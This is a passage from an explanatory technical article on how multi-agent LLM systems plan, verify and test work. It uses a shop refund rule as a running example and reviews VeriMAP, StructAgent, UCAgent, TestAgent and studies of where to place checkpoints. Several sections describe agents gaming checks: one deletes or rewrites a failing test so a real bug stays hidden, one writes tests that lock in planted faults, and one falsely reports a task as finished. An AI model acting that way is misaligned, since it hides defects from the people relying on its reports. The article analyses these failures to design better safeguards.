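| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

Dividing a task without checking the parts could lower accuracy sharply. GPT-4o-mini solved 90.0% of the school mathematics problems on its own, but only 57.2% when it followed plans written by GPT-4.1. Generic checks, in which an LLM judge evaluates whether each output satisfies its instruction, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

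With checks written by its planner, VeriMAP scored about 12 points higher than the plan without checks on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads. It scored only 0.6 points higher on MultiHopRAG, where nearly all the checks were instructions to an LLM judge. The plan without checks also passed raw text between agents instead of named values, so the checks may not explain all of VeriMAP's lead.

VeriMAP's lead over GPT-4.1 working alone is smaller: 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG, 4.1 points on BigCodeBench-Hard (three tasks out of 74) and 0.4 points on Olympiads (two problems out of 500). The paper's introduction gives 9.8 points as the gain on Olympiads, but that is the result with a different planner, OpenAI's o3. The next table shows the results when o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 replaced GPT-4.1.

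| Stronger model | System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Model alone | 31.8 | 95.5 | 58.6 |
| o3 | Plan without checks | 52.0 | 88.4 | 47.8 |
| o3 | Plan with generic LLM checks | 65.8 | 87.8 | 56.9 |
| o3 | VeriMAP | 55.8 | 89.0 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Model alone | 84.4 | 95.7 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plan without checks | 74.2 | 84.0 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plan with generic LLM checks | 79.0 | 86.4 | 38.1 |
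| Claude Sonnet 4 | VeriMAP | 64.6 | 87.6 | 47.7 |

VeriMAP still did best on competition mathematics, but on HumanEval, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 both did better alone. On MultiHopRAG, generic checks beat VeriMAP by 10 points with o3 and by more than 14 with Claude Sonnet 4, which did best of all without a plan.

Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model can already solve a problem well, writing a good plan for it may be harder than solving it. The model that carries out the sub-tasks may also matter, because all the planned systems used GPT-4o-mini for them, while the single agents used the stronger model throughout. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between kinds of check is more likely to remain valid.

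### How much was a pass worth?

The paper also reports that, on BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic checks passed wrong programs in 71.6% of tasks and rejected no correct ones. The stricter checks from VeriMAP's planner passed wrong programs in only 23.0% of tasks, but rejected correct ones in 21.6%.

The percentages seem to be shares of all tasks, because VeriMAP's false passes (6.4%) and correct answers (93.6%) on GSM8K add up to exactly 100%. If so, an answer that passed VeriMAP's checks on Olympiads was correct only about 42% of the time, barely above the 41.2% for all its answers. The checks accepted correct answers on 40.2% of the problems (the 41.2% VeriMAP solved minus the 1.0% wrongly rejected) and wrong answers on another 55.4%, so 40.2 of every 95.6 accepted answers were correct.

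The checks were still useful during the work. When Xu and colleagues allowed only one round, with no retries or new plans, VeriMAP solved 32.0% of the Olympiads problems instead of 41.2%. Rejections led to better attempts, even though a pass in the final results was not reliable. The extra computing added about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each task.

### Do contracts help on their own?

A planner can also tell a worker exactly what it will receive and must return, without adding a separate check. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) studied this with skill packages, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. An agent can read a package's instructions and do the job itself, or it can hand the job to a *subagent*, a separate run of the model that starts with only the instructions and inputs it is given and returns only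 its result.

The original packages, written by people, rarely specified their inputs or outputs. The researchers created new ones that did. For example, one new package converts a security scanner's report into a standard list. Its contract specifies the inputs as the report's location, the severity level to keep and the required columns. The specified output is a list of records with eight named fields, including the software package, its version and the severity of the problem.

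With the original packages, an agent working alone matched or beat one that used subagents, for every model tested. Agents that used subagents did better once they had the new packages, and the smaller models gained the most. A subagent can easily solve the wrong problem if it doesn't know what it will receive or what it must return, and it can't look this up in the main agent's conversation.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts, because the new packages also contained different instructions. The researchers derived those instructions from successful attempts at the same tasks, which they could do for only 64 of the benchmark's 87 tasks. So the result supports contracts combined with good step-by-step instructions. The subagents also used substantially more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), partly because the main agent had to repeat information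 to them.

A smaller test with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, suggests which parts are worth giving to subagents. Piriyakulkij and colleagues arranged the packages in a hierarchy whose upper levels only helped the agent choose a package. The main agent did best when it made these choices itself and used subagents for the packages with contracts. The researchers argue that giving the choice to a subagent gains little because choosing a package has no clear input and output of its own.

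### A record of required outcomes

VeriMAP divides a task by the work to be done. A planner can instead list the conditions that must hold when the task is complete and leave the agent some freedom in how to meet them. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that operate ordinary desktop programs.

The system turns the user's request into a list of required outcomes. Each entry describes an outcome, names any others it depends on and suggests what evidence would confirm it. Each entry also has a status of pending, verified or reverted. A planner chooses what to attempt next and an actor clicks and types, but only a verifier can change a status, after looking at the evidence. It can later change a verified outcome's status to reverted, for instance if another step has overwritten the relevant file.

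The verifier can inspect the screen or request one of seven kinds of programmed check. These look for:

- text in a file
- the address of the open web page
- a control or message on the screen
- the contents of a spreadsheet
- the contents of a text document
- the contents of a slide presentation
- the result of a read-only system command

In one task, the agent had to fill in 21 cells with the host cities of three machine-learning conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. It reported that it had finished when only eight were complete. StructAgent rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 cities were filled in. A comparison system without such a check looked up some cities correctly but left many cells blank, and one cell contained a search query.

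On OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, the system raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2%. It raised the rate of the stronger MiniMax-M3 only from 75.2% to 78.9%. These figures compare the full system with a model alone, so the gains include the effects of the system's planner, memory and tools. Agent S3, another multi-part system, reached 60.2% with the same Qwen model. On tasks that cross several programs, Agent S3 did better, with 54.0% against the first system's 44.5%.

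Wu and colleagues tested the verifier more directly on 354 runs. A verifier given only screenshots recognized 67% of the tasks that had succeeded, while one that could also use programmed checks recognized 81%. When they declared success, the two were right about equally often. The researchers then reviewed 100 cases in which the two disagreed about an intermediate step. The verifier with programmed checks was right in 63, the screenshot verifier was right in 31, and 6 were unclear. Some of the mistakes came from programmed checks that used outdated information or tested something only loosely related to the goal.

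The approach worked best when a program could check for success by reading, for example, a file or a setting. When success depends on how a document looks, the verifier has to judge it from the screen instead. The summary example has the same limit, since a program can confirm a quotation but can't judge the emphasis.

The researchers also examined 83 failed runs. They attributed 33% mainly to the actor, 30% to the planner, 30% to the verifier and 7% to the environment. So a plan can still be bad even when it lists outcomes.

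### When the planner misreads the task

Suppose VeriMAP's planner misreads "through day 30" as "until day 30". It tells the executor that the half refund starts on day 30 and writes a Python check that requires half the price for that day. The executor follows its instruction, and the check passes.

The result could be worse if the planner also passes on the shop's rule. An executor that reads the rule correctly will enter a full refund for day 30, and the check will reject it because the plan and the check come from the same misreading of the rule. After three failed attempts, the planner that made the mistake will write the new plan.

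Xu and colleagues acknowledge that VeriMAP depends heavily on its planner, and that badly specified checks could reinforce flawed reasoning. They did not measure how often a misreading ends up in both the plan and the checks. Konstantinou (2026) studied a related problem in *On the risk of coding before testing* and found that when a model writes tests after seeing faulty code, it often copies the fault into the tests. Those tests had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently of the code.

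Formal specifications can have the same weakness. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement and an incorrect program. Sometimes the model wrote a specification that matched the program instead of the requirement, so a proof tool would have accepted the bug. This happened even with simple programs. Much more often, the incorrect program failed to satisfy the specification. When it did satisfy the specification, this was more often because the program had misled the model than because the specification was too weak.

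A plan can also be wrong in how its parts fit together. In an example from *VReAct*, an agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator. The navigator had explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where a certain man was born. The correct answer was Sebastian Cabot. The agent's plan had four steps, and the third was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region in the result of subtask 2". But the second step was supposed to find a person, not a region. The agent carried on and arrived at James Cook. Each of the first three results passed its check because it was a real answer of the expected type and appeared in a source.

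A simple program could catch this before any work begins by comparing the type of output one part should produce with the type of input the next part needs. The *VReAct* design includes this comparison, but the pilot study did not. The pilot asked only five questions, twice each. The version with checks but no planner answered eight of the ten, and adding a planner reduced this to one. However, the pilot used a small model limited to 12 steps. A four-part plan left just three steps for each part, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to bad plans.

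Using a language model to judge the plans did not solve the problem. The judge rejected all five plans it was given, and its recurring reason was that the plan did not guarantee that two descriptions referred to the same thing. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so rewriting the plans could not help. The same model had also written the plans, and *VReAct* warns that such a judge shares the planner's blind spots. The paper suggests using a stronger model as the judge, or asking the judge only questions that a program can supply evidence for.

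For the refund job, one such question is what the shop should pay on days 29, 30 and 31. A person or a different model can answer it from the written rule without seeing the plan, and a program can then compare the answers with the values in the planner's checks. If the two values for day 30 differ, someone has to reread the rule before any agent writes a test.

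## How does a multi-agent test pipeline turn a requirement into validated tests?

Once the shop has confirmed what it should pay on days 29, 30 and 31, agents still have to turn the rule into tests, run them and interpret the results. The table shows one way to divide that work, with a checkpoint after each stage. The agents can be separate models or a single model that receives new instructions for each stage.

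| Stage | Agent | Artifact | Check | Where rejected work returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test conditions | Analyst | Numbered list of situations to test, each citing a clause of the rule | A program looks for clauses without a condition, and a person or another model compares the list with the rule | Analyst |
| 2. Test cases | Designer | A day, a price and an expected refund for each condition | Another model works out the refunds from the rule alone, and a program compares the answers | Designer, or the analyst if a condition is unclear |
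| 3. Executable tests | Test writer | Test file | The file compiles, and a program compares its values with the test cases | Test writer |
| 4. Run | Runner | Run report | A program confirms that every test ran on the right version of the shop's program | Runner, or the test writer if a test crashed |
| 5. Diagnosis | Investigator | A cause for each failure, with evidence | A reviewer compares the evidence with the rule | Investigator |
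| 6. Test of the suite | Suite tester | List of planted faults that the tests missed | A reviewer sets aside the faults that don't change any refund | Suite tester; if a test is missing, the designer |
| 7. Release | Release agent | Report linking each clause to its tests and their results | A program looks for missing links and unexplained failures, then a person decides | The stage with the missing link or explanation |

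### The refund rule, stage by stage

A *test condition* is a situation worth testing, such as the last day a full refund is available. A *test case* adds exact inputs and an expected result. Suppose the designer bases every test case on a $4 notebook.

| Condition | Day | Expected refund | The program pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. An ordinary day in the full-refund period | 10 | $4 | $4 |
| C2. The last day of the full refund | 30 | $4 | $2 |
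| C3. The first day of the half refund | 31 | $2 | $2 |
| C4. The last day of the half refund | 60 | $2 | $2 |
| C5. The first day without a refund | 61 | $0 | $0 |

The test writer then turns each case into code. The test for C2 looks like this:

```
def test_C2_last_day_of_full_refund():
    assert refund(price=4, day=30) == 4
```

The test's name includes the condition's number, so anyone who sees the test fail can look up the condition and the clause it came from.

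When the runner executes the file, four tests pass and C2 fails. The run report is still correct, because this stage checks only whether all five tests ran on the right program. If the checkpoint rejected any report with a failure, the agents would have to get rid of the failure before they could continue.

The investigator has to decide where the mistake is. The test writer may have copied the case wrongly, the designer may have misread the rule, or the program may be wrong. Here the test matches the case, and the case matches the words "through day 30", so the investigator reports a bug in the program.

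Next, the suite tester uses mutation testing to look for gaps in the tests. Mutation tools normally need tests that pass on the original program, so the suite tester runs this stage after the shop has fixed the bug, or leaves out C2 for now. Suppose the tool changes `price / 2` to `price - 2`. All five tests still give the same results, because half of $4 and $4 minus $2 are both $2. The designer adds a case with a $10 item on day 45. The correct refund is $5, but the altered program refunds $8.

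The final report lists each clause of the rule with its conditions, tests and latest results. If the shop hasn't fixed the bug yet, the report shows C2 as failing, with the investigator's explanation. The tests can be complete even though the program isn't ready for release.

### Why the day-30 test must stay as it is

An agent told to deliver a passing test file has easier options than reporting a bug. It can delete the test for day 30 or change the expected refund from $4 to $2. Either way, every remaining test passes, and the shop doesn't learn that it is underpaying customers. An altered test will also fail once someone corrects the program, when the original would have passed and confirmed the fix.

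A pipeline can prevent this by separating repairs to a test's code from changes to its expected result. The test writer may fix whatever stops a test from running, such as a misspelled function name. Only the designer may change an expected refund, and the designer has to justify the change using the rule, regardless of what the program pays.

### UCAgent: one agent, 31 stages

*UCAgent* follows a similar process for chip designs, from specification to bug report. Engineers can't patch most circuits after manufacture, and the paper cites an industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects in 2024 succeeded on the first manufacturing attempt.

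A single agent goes through all 31 stages, using tools to read documents, write code and run simulations. The results are therefore evidence about staged work with checkpoints, not about the benefits of using multiple agents.

The agent begins by reading the design documents and listing the functions to test. It then sets up an environment for simulating the circuit and writes a *coverage model*, which is code that records which of the listed conditions have occurred during simulation. In the last stages, it writes the tests, runs them and analyses any bugs. The agent works in Python, although chip engineers normally use SystemVerilog. The paper explains that models have had much more Python to learn from. One large public collection of code contains 178 GB of Python and less than 1 GB of SystemVerilog.

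The checking programs examine document format, code compilation, the coverage model and the test reports. If they reject an artifact, the agent receives the error messages and tries again. Users can also add checks in which another model reviews the work or the system waits for an engineer.

UCAgent records how often each stage fails and how long it takes. When checks kept rejecting the work from a stage, the developers split that stage into smaller ones, eventually reaching 31 stages.

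### Labels that link the specification to the tests

Agents tend to change names and add things when they write one document from another. In one example from the paper, Qwen3-Coder-Plus listed the features of a UART, a circuit that sends and receives data one bit at a time. When it then wrote a coverage model from the list, it changed "overrun" to "overflow" and added "underrun", a condition that UARTs don't normally have.

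UCAgent requires labels at three levels to catch such changes. The table shows labels for a circuit that adds floating-point numbers, with possible equivalents for the refund rule.

| Level | Circuit | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Function group (FG) | `FG-ARITHMETIC` | `FG-REFUNDS` |
| Function (FC) | `FC-VFADD`, addition | `FC-FULL`, the full refund |
| Check point (CK) | `CK-FP16`, addition of 16-bit numbers | `CK-DAY-30`, the last day |

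The agent labels the functions it finds in the specification and must use the same labels in the coverage model. A program then compares the two sets of labels. A label that appears only in the coverage model is invented or misspelled, and a label that appears only in the specification list belongs to a function the agent left out of the model. In the UART example, "overflow" and "underrun" would appear only in the coverage model, and "overrun" would be missing from it.

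The tests must also name the check points they cover. After a run, a program checks that each named check point exists in the specification list and that the tests have exercised every check point on the list. If a test fails, the program also checks that its check point appears in the bug analysis. A failing test for `CK-DAY-30` could therefore stay in the suite, as long as the agent recorded the failure there.

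These comparisons can't find a condition that the agent left out of its first list. The agent writes that list itself, and the check on it covers the format of the labels and whether there are enough of them, such as at least one function group. If the agent overlooks day 30 when it reads the rule, the list, the coverage model and the tests can all match and still miss the bug.

### What UCAgent achieved

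The developers tried the system on six circuit modules. On four of them, they compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, all models from 2025. These runs took 40 to 180 minutes. The table gives code coverage and *functional coverage*, which is the share of the listed conditions that the tests exercised.

| Module | Lines of code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UART 16550 | 268 | Code coverage typically 70–80%, functional coverage generally above 86% |
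| ALU754, floating-point arithmetic | 572 | Code coverage typically 70–80%, functional coverage generally above 86% |
| IntegerDivider | 1,024 | Code coverage above 97%, functional coverage 100% |
| ICache-WayLookup, part of a processor's cache | 3,483 | Code coverage 55–91% |
| LaneFAdd, floating-point addition | 1,283 | Three previously unknown bugs |
| PageTableWalker, memory address translation | 155,408 | Completed within 8 hours with human help |

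The functional coverage figures are hard to compare because each model writes its own list of conditions, and full coverage of a short list may involve less testing than partial coverage of a long one. GPT-5 reached 100% on all four modules, but its lists averaged 73 items. Claude's averaged 137, with 268 for the UART.

Full coverage also doesn't guarantee correct expected results. Functional coverage for the divider was 100% with every model, but Qwen3-Coder-Plus repeatedly gave the wrong expected result for dividing −2³¹ by −1. The true answer, 2³¹, doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit number, so the processor specification defines what the circuit should return instead.

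Writing tests caused the most difficulty. On the UART, Claude went through 67 failed iterations before the checks accepted its tests. The paper presents this as a sign that the system is robust, because the agent eventually finished. But the number of retries doesn't show how much of that work made the tests better at finding bugs and how much only satisfied the checks.

Claude found the three new bugs in a module that no one had verified before. They involved special values in two 16-bit number formats, and the labels helped the designers locate the bugs. The default workflow could not handle the largest module, so the developers brought in people to help.

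The paper doesn't test the system without its checkpoints, without its labels or with fewer stages, and it doesn't compare the system with another verification system. The results therefore show what the complete system can do, but not how much the checkpoints contributed. The code is public, and the *UCAgent* repository also links to workshop materials from RISC-V Summit Europe 2026.

### A reviewer that can revise the requirements

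Sometimes an agent can see that the list of conditions is incomplete only after the tests have run. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents TestAgent, a system whose reviewer can add missing conditions at that point. TestAgent writes unit tests, which test one small part of a program at a time, such as the function that calculates a refund.

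TestAgent has three agents. A planner summarizes what the function does and writes test requirements for ordinary inputs, boundary cases and errors. A generator writes the tests, runs them and investigates failures. The reviewer then looks at the results, including which lines the tests ran and which planted faults they missed, and chooses among four actions:

- accept the test
- discard it
- return it with suggestions for improvement
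- add new test requirements

In the $4 notebook example, a reviewer that saw the `price - 2` mutant survive could use the last action to add a requirement to test other prices. All three agents can also search a map of the project's code that shows, for instance, which functions call one another.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 1,454 functions from six open-source Java projects. They compared it with two other LLM-based systems, ChatUniTest and HITS, and with EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for high-coverage tests without a language model. All three LLM-based systems used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

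| System | Tests that ran successfully | Line coverage | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 98.1% | 82.1% | 43.6% |
| ChatUniTest | 66.1% | 72.4% | 51.8% |
| HITS | 81.7% | 82.4% | 63.1% |
| TestAgent | 97.5% | 92.3% | 83.7% |
| TestAgent without the reviewer | 94.9% | 88.5% | 77.6% |
| TestAgent without the code map | 86.9% | 75.7% | 66.1% |

EvoSuite's tests nearly always ran but missed more than half of the planted faults. Removing TestAgent's reviewer lowered its fault detection by about 6 percentage points, and removing the code map lowered it by almost 18, so access to the right information about the code mattered more than the reviewer. The researchers ran each system only once because of the cost, so some smaller differences could be due to chance.

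With the smaller Qwen3-30B model, the system detected 55% of the faults planted in 658 functions from four private industrial projects, against 37% for EvoSuite and 46% for ChatUniTest. It took about 300 seconds per function, compared with 19 seconds for EvoSuite.

When a test fails and TestAgent's generator flags the program as the possible cause, three other models examine the test, the error message and the generator's reasoning. TestAgent keeps the test in the suite as a possible bug report only if all three agree that the program is at fault. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 167 tests kept this way and confirmed that 154 had found real bugs, but they don't report how many real bugs the vote rejected. Individually, the three models classified 21%, 46% and 24% of the failures they examined as real defects, so requiring all three to agree is a strict criterion.

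The planner derives its requirements from the function's code, so a mistake in the code can become a requirement. Most of the bugs TestAgent found were easier to recognize from the code alone than the shop's bug would be. About 70% involved poor handling of invalid inputs, such as missing values, and only 19% were cases where the program didn't do what it was meant to do.

### Pipelines that leave more to engineers

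A chip-verification system called MAVF relies on people for some of its checks. *A Multi-Agent Generative AI Framework for IC Module-Level Verification Automation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company Jaguar Microsystems divided the work among four agents. The agents extract information from the design documents, plan the tests, design the *testbench* (the software that drives the circuit and examines its responses) and write the testbench code.

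Each stage has its own check. After planning, for example, a table matches tests to the features that need testing, so that none is left without a test. Engineers review the testbench design before an agent writes the code. The researchers found that correcting the design during this review took much less work than fixing the code from a fully automatic run.

MAVF was tested on three modules that engineers had already verified and sent for manufacture. With engineers correcting its output, it cut human time by 83% on a module of 1,706 lines, 73% on one of 4,565 lines and 50% on one of 20,495 lines. On the 4,565-line module, it was also more accurate without human help than the same model in an ordinary chat. Accuracy fell as the modules became more complex, especially for code. This trend is based on three modules from one company and may not hold elsewhere.

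Meta's system for datacenter hardware stops at the test plan. *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms* (Ghali, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that plan tests in which engineers deliberately cause a fault and check whether the equipment detects it and recovers. One agent sorts the parts list by function, and another extracts known failures from engineering documents. A third combines their work, fills in missing details and proposes new tests.

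The second agent must leave a field blank if the source document doesn't contain the information. The third may fill blanks but can't overwrite anything from the source. Every test in the plan has a tag showing whether it came from the documents or the agent, so a reviewer knows which tests need closer attention.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the source documents | 31 | 37 |
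| Tests added by the agent | 23 | 19 |
| Added tests accepted by an engineer | 18 | 13 |

Ghali and colleagues describe the added tests as coverage increases of 74% and 51%. If we count only the tests that engineers accepted, the plans grew by 58% and 35%. All four figures measure growth in the number of tests, not the share of possible failures that the plans cover.

A panel of three Claude models had accepted about 83% of the added tests on Platform A and 75% on Platform B, close to the engineers' rates of 78% and 68%. Of the 11 tests the engineers rejected, eight repeated existing coverage, two could have been dangerous to carry out, and one was physically impossible. The engineers found most of the added tests reasonable, but the study doesn't report results from running the accepted ones, so it doesn't show whether they find faults.

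### When a pipeline stops only after the tests pass

*The Rise of Agentic Testing* uses a simpler stopping rule. Its agents write tests, run them and revise them until coverage is at least 95% and no more than 2% of the tests fail, or until they have completed eight rounds. Elsewhere, the paper gives the failure limit as zero. The reviewing agent repairs or replaces failing tests, and the loop has no step for reporting a bug in the program.

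This rule would cause the problem described above if it were applied to the five refund tests. One of the five fails, so the failure rate is 20% and the loop continues. The agents can't change the shop's program, but they can change the expected refund for day 30 or remove the test. If they remove it, the failure rate drops to zero. Coverage stays at 100%, because the tests for days 10, 31, 60 and 61 run every line of the program. The loop then stops, although the agents have removed the only test that showed the bug.

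The agents could also satisfy the rule by adding tests. With 45 more passing tests, the failure rate would be one in 50, or exactly 2%. The original test would still fail, but the stopping rule would not require anyone to investigate it.

The paper reports that the loop raised average coverage from 72.4% to 94.8% and reduced the share of invalid or failing tests from 38.2% to 14.7%. The loop stopped after 5.2 rounds on average, but the paper doesn't explain why the final share of invalid or failing tests was so far above the 2% limit. Its conclusion mentions a 33% reduction in defects after deployment, but the experiments section doesn't report that measurement, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the revised tests found more bugs.

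Other systems repair failing tests too. *KTester* (2025) sends mismatches between expected and actual results to a model for correction. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) describes a system that does the same until all tests pass, on the stated assumption that a failure is the fault of the test, not the program. Users who suspect the program can inspect the failures. The assumption is reasonable when the program is already known to work and the tests only need to detect later changes.

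### How often do passing tests protect a bug?

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured what happens when that assumption is wrong. They planted faults in 145 past code changes from three open-source Python projects, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some other test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before and after each change, with the fault included, and had it write a test for the changed lines, allowing up to six attempts to make the test pass.

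The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct version, which the model had not seen.

| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

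Tests in the first row are like a test that expects half a refund on day 30. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary function call produce an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

The second row contains the useful tests, which expose the fault. The usual acceptance rule would have discarded all of them because they never passed on the code the model was working with. The researchers kept them only for the study. Of the tests that did pass on the faulty code, 11% to 29%, depending on the project, would fail on the corrected code.

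Such tests can stay in a project for a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues followed them through up to 49 later code changes. At the end, 83% to 91% still passed only on the faulty code, and nearly all the others no longer did because someone had rewritten the code containing the fault. The projects' own tests later exposed 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

The study used planted faults and one fairly small model, which had no separate statement of what the code should do. An agent given the refund rule might do better. Still, the result shows why passing on the current program is a poor criterion for keeping a test.

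The refund pipeline would do better to stop when every condition has a test, every test has run, and someone has checked the explanation for every failure against the written rule. UCAgent's requirement to record failing check points partly achieves this. But an agent could still avoid recording and explaining a failure by changing the expected result before it submits the report. The pipeline can prevent this by storing the approved test cases where the test writer can't edit them and comparing the test file with them again after every repair.

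## Where in the pipeline should the checkpoints go?

The refund pipeline has a checkpoint after every stage. Each one takes resources, and a team that can't run them all has to decide which to keep. The choice depends on how errors build up from stage to stage, where a check can still detect them, and how much harm they do if missed.

### How errors build up along a pipeline

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, a November 2026 paper by Anand and Singh, models a chain of stages with two numbers. One is *g*, the chance that a stage makes a new error. The other is *r*, the chance that a check on the stage's input catches an inherited error, which is one that an earlier stage made. If *m* is the share of artifacts that are wrong after one stage, the share that are wrong after the next is

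*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*)*m*

The first term covers new errors, and the second covers inherited errors that the check misses. After many stages the share stops changing, and solving for that value gives

*g* / (*g* + *r* − *gr*)

If each stage makes an error 5% of the time and each check catches 80% of inherited errors, the share of faulty outputs approaches 0.05 / 0.81, or about 6.2%, as stages are added. Without checks, it approaches 100%. The table shows how quickly the two cases diverge when the first stage starts from sound input. The last row uses 31 stages, the number in UCAgent.

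| Stages completed | Wrong artifacts, no checks | Wrong artifacts, checks that catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| 7 | 30.2% | 6.2% |
| 31 | 79.6% | 6.2% |

Better checks can't reduce the share below 5%, because each one covers only the input to a stage. Mistakes made in the last stage go uncaught unless there is also a check on the final output.

Under the same model, a better check is worth using if its extra cost is no more than the loss from a wrong artifact multiplied by 1 − *g*, the share of inputs that are already wrong, and the improvement in the catch rate. Suppose a wrong artifact costs the shop $100 and *g* is still 5%.

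| Inputs already wrong | Most a first check is worth, if it catches 80% | Most an upgrade from 80% to 95% is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | $4.71 | $0.88 |
| 30% | $22.80 | $4.28 |

Adding a cheap check where there was none is worth about five times as much as the upgrade. These figures are for a fixed share of wrong inputs, which is what the team would see if it changed only one check. Upgrading the checks at every stage also improves the inputs, and the long-run share of wrong artifacts falls from 6.2% to 5.2%, which is worth about $0.92 per artifact.

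Anand and Singh tested their formulas mainly on simulations of the model itself. They did not calibrate the model on deployed systems, so the percentages above are only illustrations. The model treats every artifact as entirely right or entirely wrong, assumes that errors are independent, and leaves out false rejections. Each stage can have its own rates, but someone has to measure them.

### Early errors become harder to find

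Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how well checks detect an error as it moves along a pipeline of four agents that answers questions about company accounts. A researcher extracts figures from the filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer looks for inconsistencies. Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's text.

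After the researcher had finished, a program changed 346 of the researcher's figures across 140 questions. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of sales becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report because its parts agree.

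Singh and Pawar then applied two checks to each agent's output. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, looked for suspicious claims without seeing the correct figures. A program compared the numbers with reference values, including the researcher's original output.

| Output checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
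| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came before the reviewer, which edited the text without transforming it. Stronger models did better on the researcher's output, where the best of five found 87.0% of the errors. They generally missed wrong dollar amounts more often than wrong percentages, because a figure for a company's costs can be 15% too high and still look plausible.

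In another experiment, the researchers ran three versions of the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. In the second, a program compared the finished report with the reference values. In the third, the same program ran at all three handoffs and passed corrections on to the next agent.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that reached the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
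| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

### Was it the timing?

The comparison changed both when the check ran and whether it could trigger a correction. The end check ran after the last agent and could not trigger one, so it could not have removed any errors or caused the 2.3-point difference from the unchecked pipeline. Anthropic's end-of-build evaluator, by contrast, could send the application back for repair. In the first experiment, the program still found 67% of the errors in the final output, so an end check that could return a report might have removed many of them.

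The handoff checks also had the advantage of access to the correct figures, which few teams could provide. They flagged a correct value in only 1 of 266 interventions. A pipeline that relies only on a model's judgment of what looks suspicious would have detection rates closer to GPT-4o's in the table.

The conclusion that the first handoff is worth more than the other two combined is also less certain than it looks. The checks at the three handoffs flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. If the checks had worked independently, together they would have caught about 89% (1 − 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893), but they caught 76.9%. The second and third checks mostly flagged errors that the first had already flagged, and together added only 1.5 points.

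A second check can still be useful. After the first check, 70.2% of the planted errors were still in the analyst's output, even though the check had flagged most of them. After the second check, 24.6% were in the writer's output. Agents seem to have ignored many corrections the first time, in which case the second check helped by repeating them. The experiment didn't include a version with only the first check, which would have settled this.

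The 10.7% for the last handoff appears to be a share of all 346 planted errors, about three quarters of which had already gone from the text. If so, the last check flagged roughly four in ten of the errors that remained. Singh and Pawar instead take the figure to mean that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative.

The lower quality score has a simpler explanation. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report. The score covered only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure lost no points.

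The fall in detection from the first agent to the last is still good evidence for checking early, because the same program did the checking each time. But some of the fall may come from errors that had disappeared on their own. In the unchecked version of the second pipeline, 39% of the planted errors never reached the final report.

### Late errors have no one to correct them

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a fault at each position in a workflow reduced the accuracy of the final answer. They used a planner model to generate more than 100 workflow graphs for reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks. They ran each workflow normally, then introduced a fault at one step, reran everything after it and recorded the drop in accuracy. Some faults changed the step's instructions, some removed part of the information it received, and some replaced its output. The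 mix of fault types followed the frequencies that an earlier study had found in real failures.

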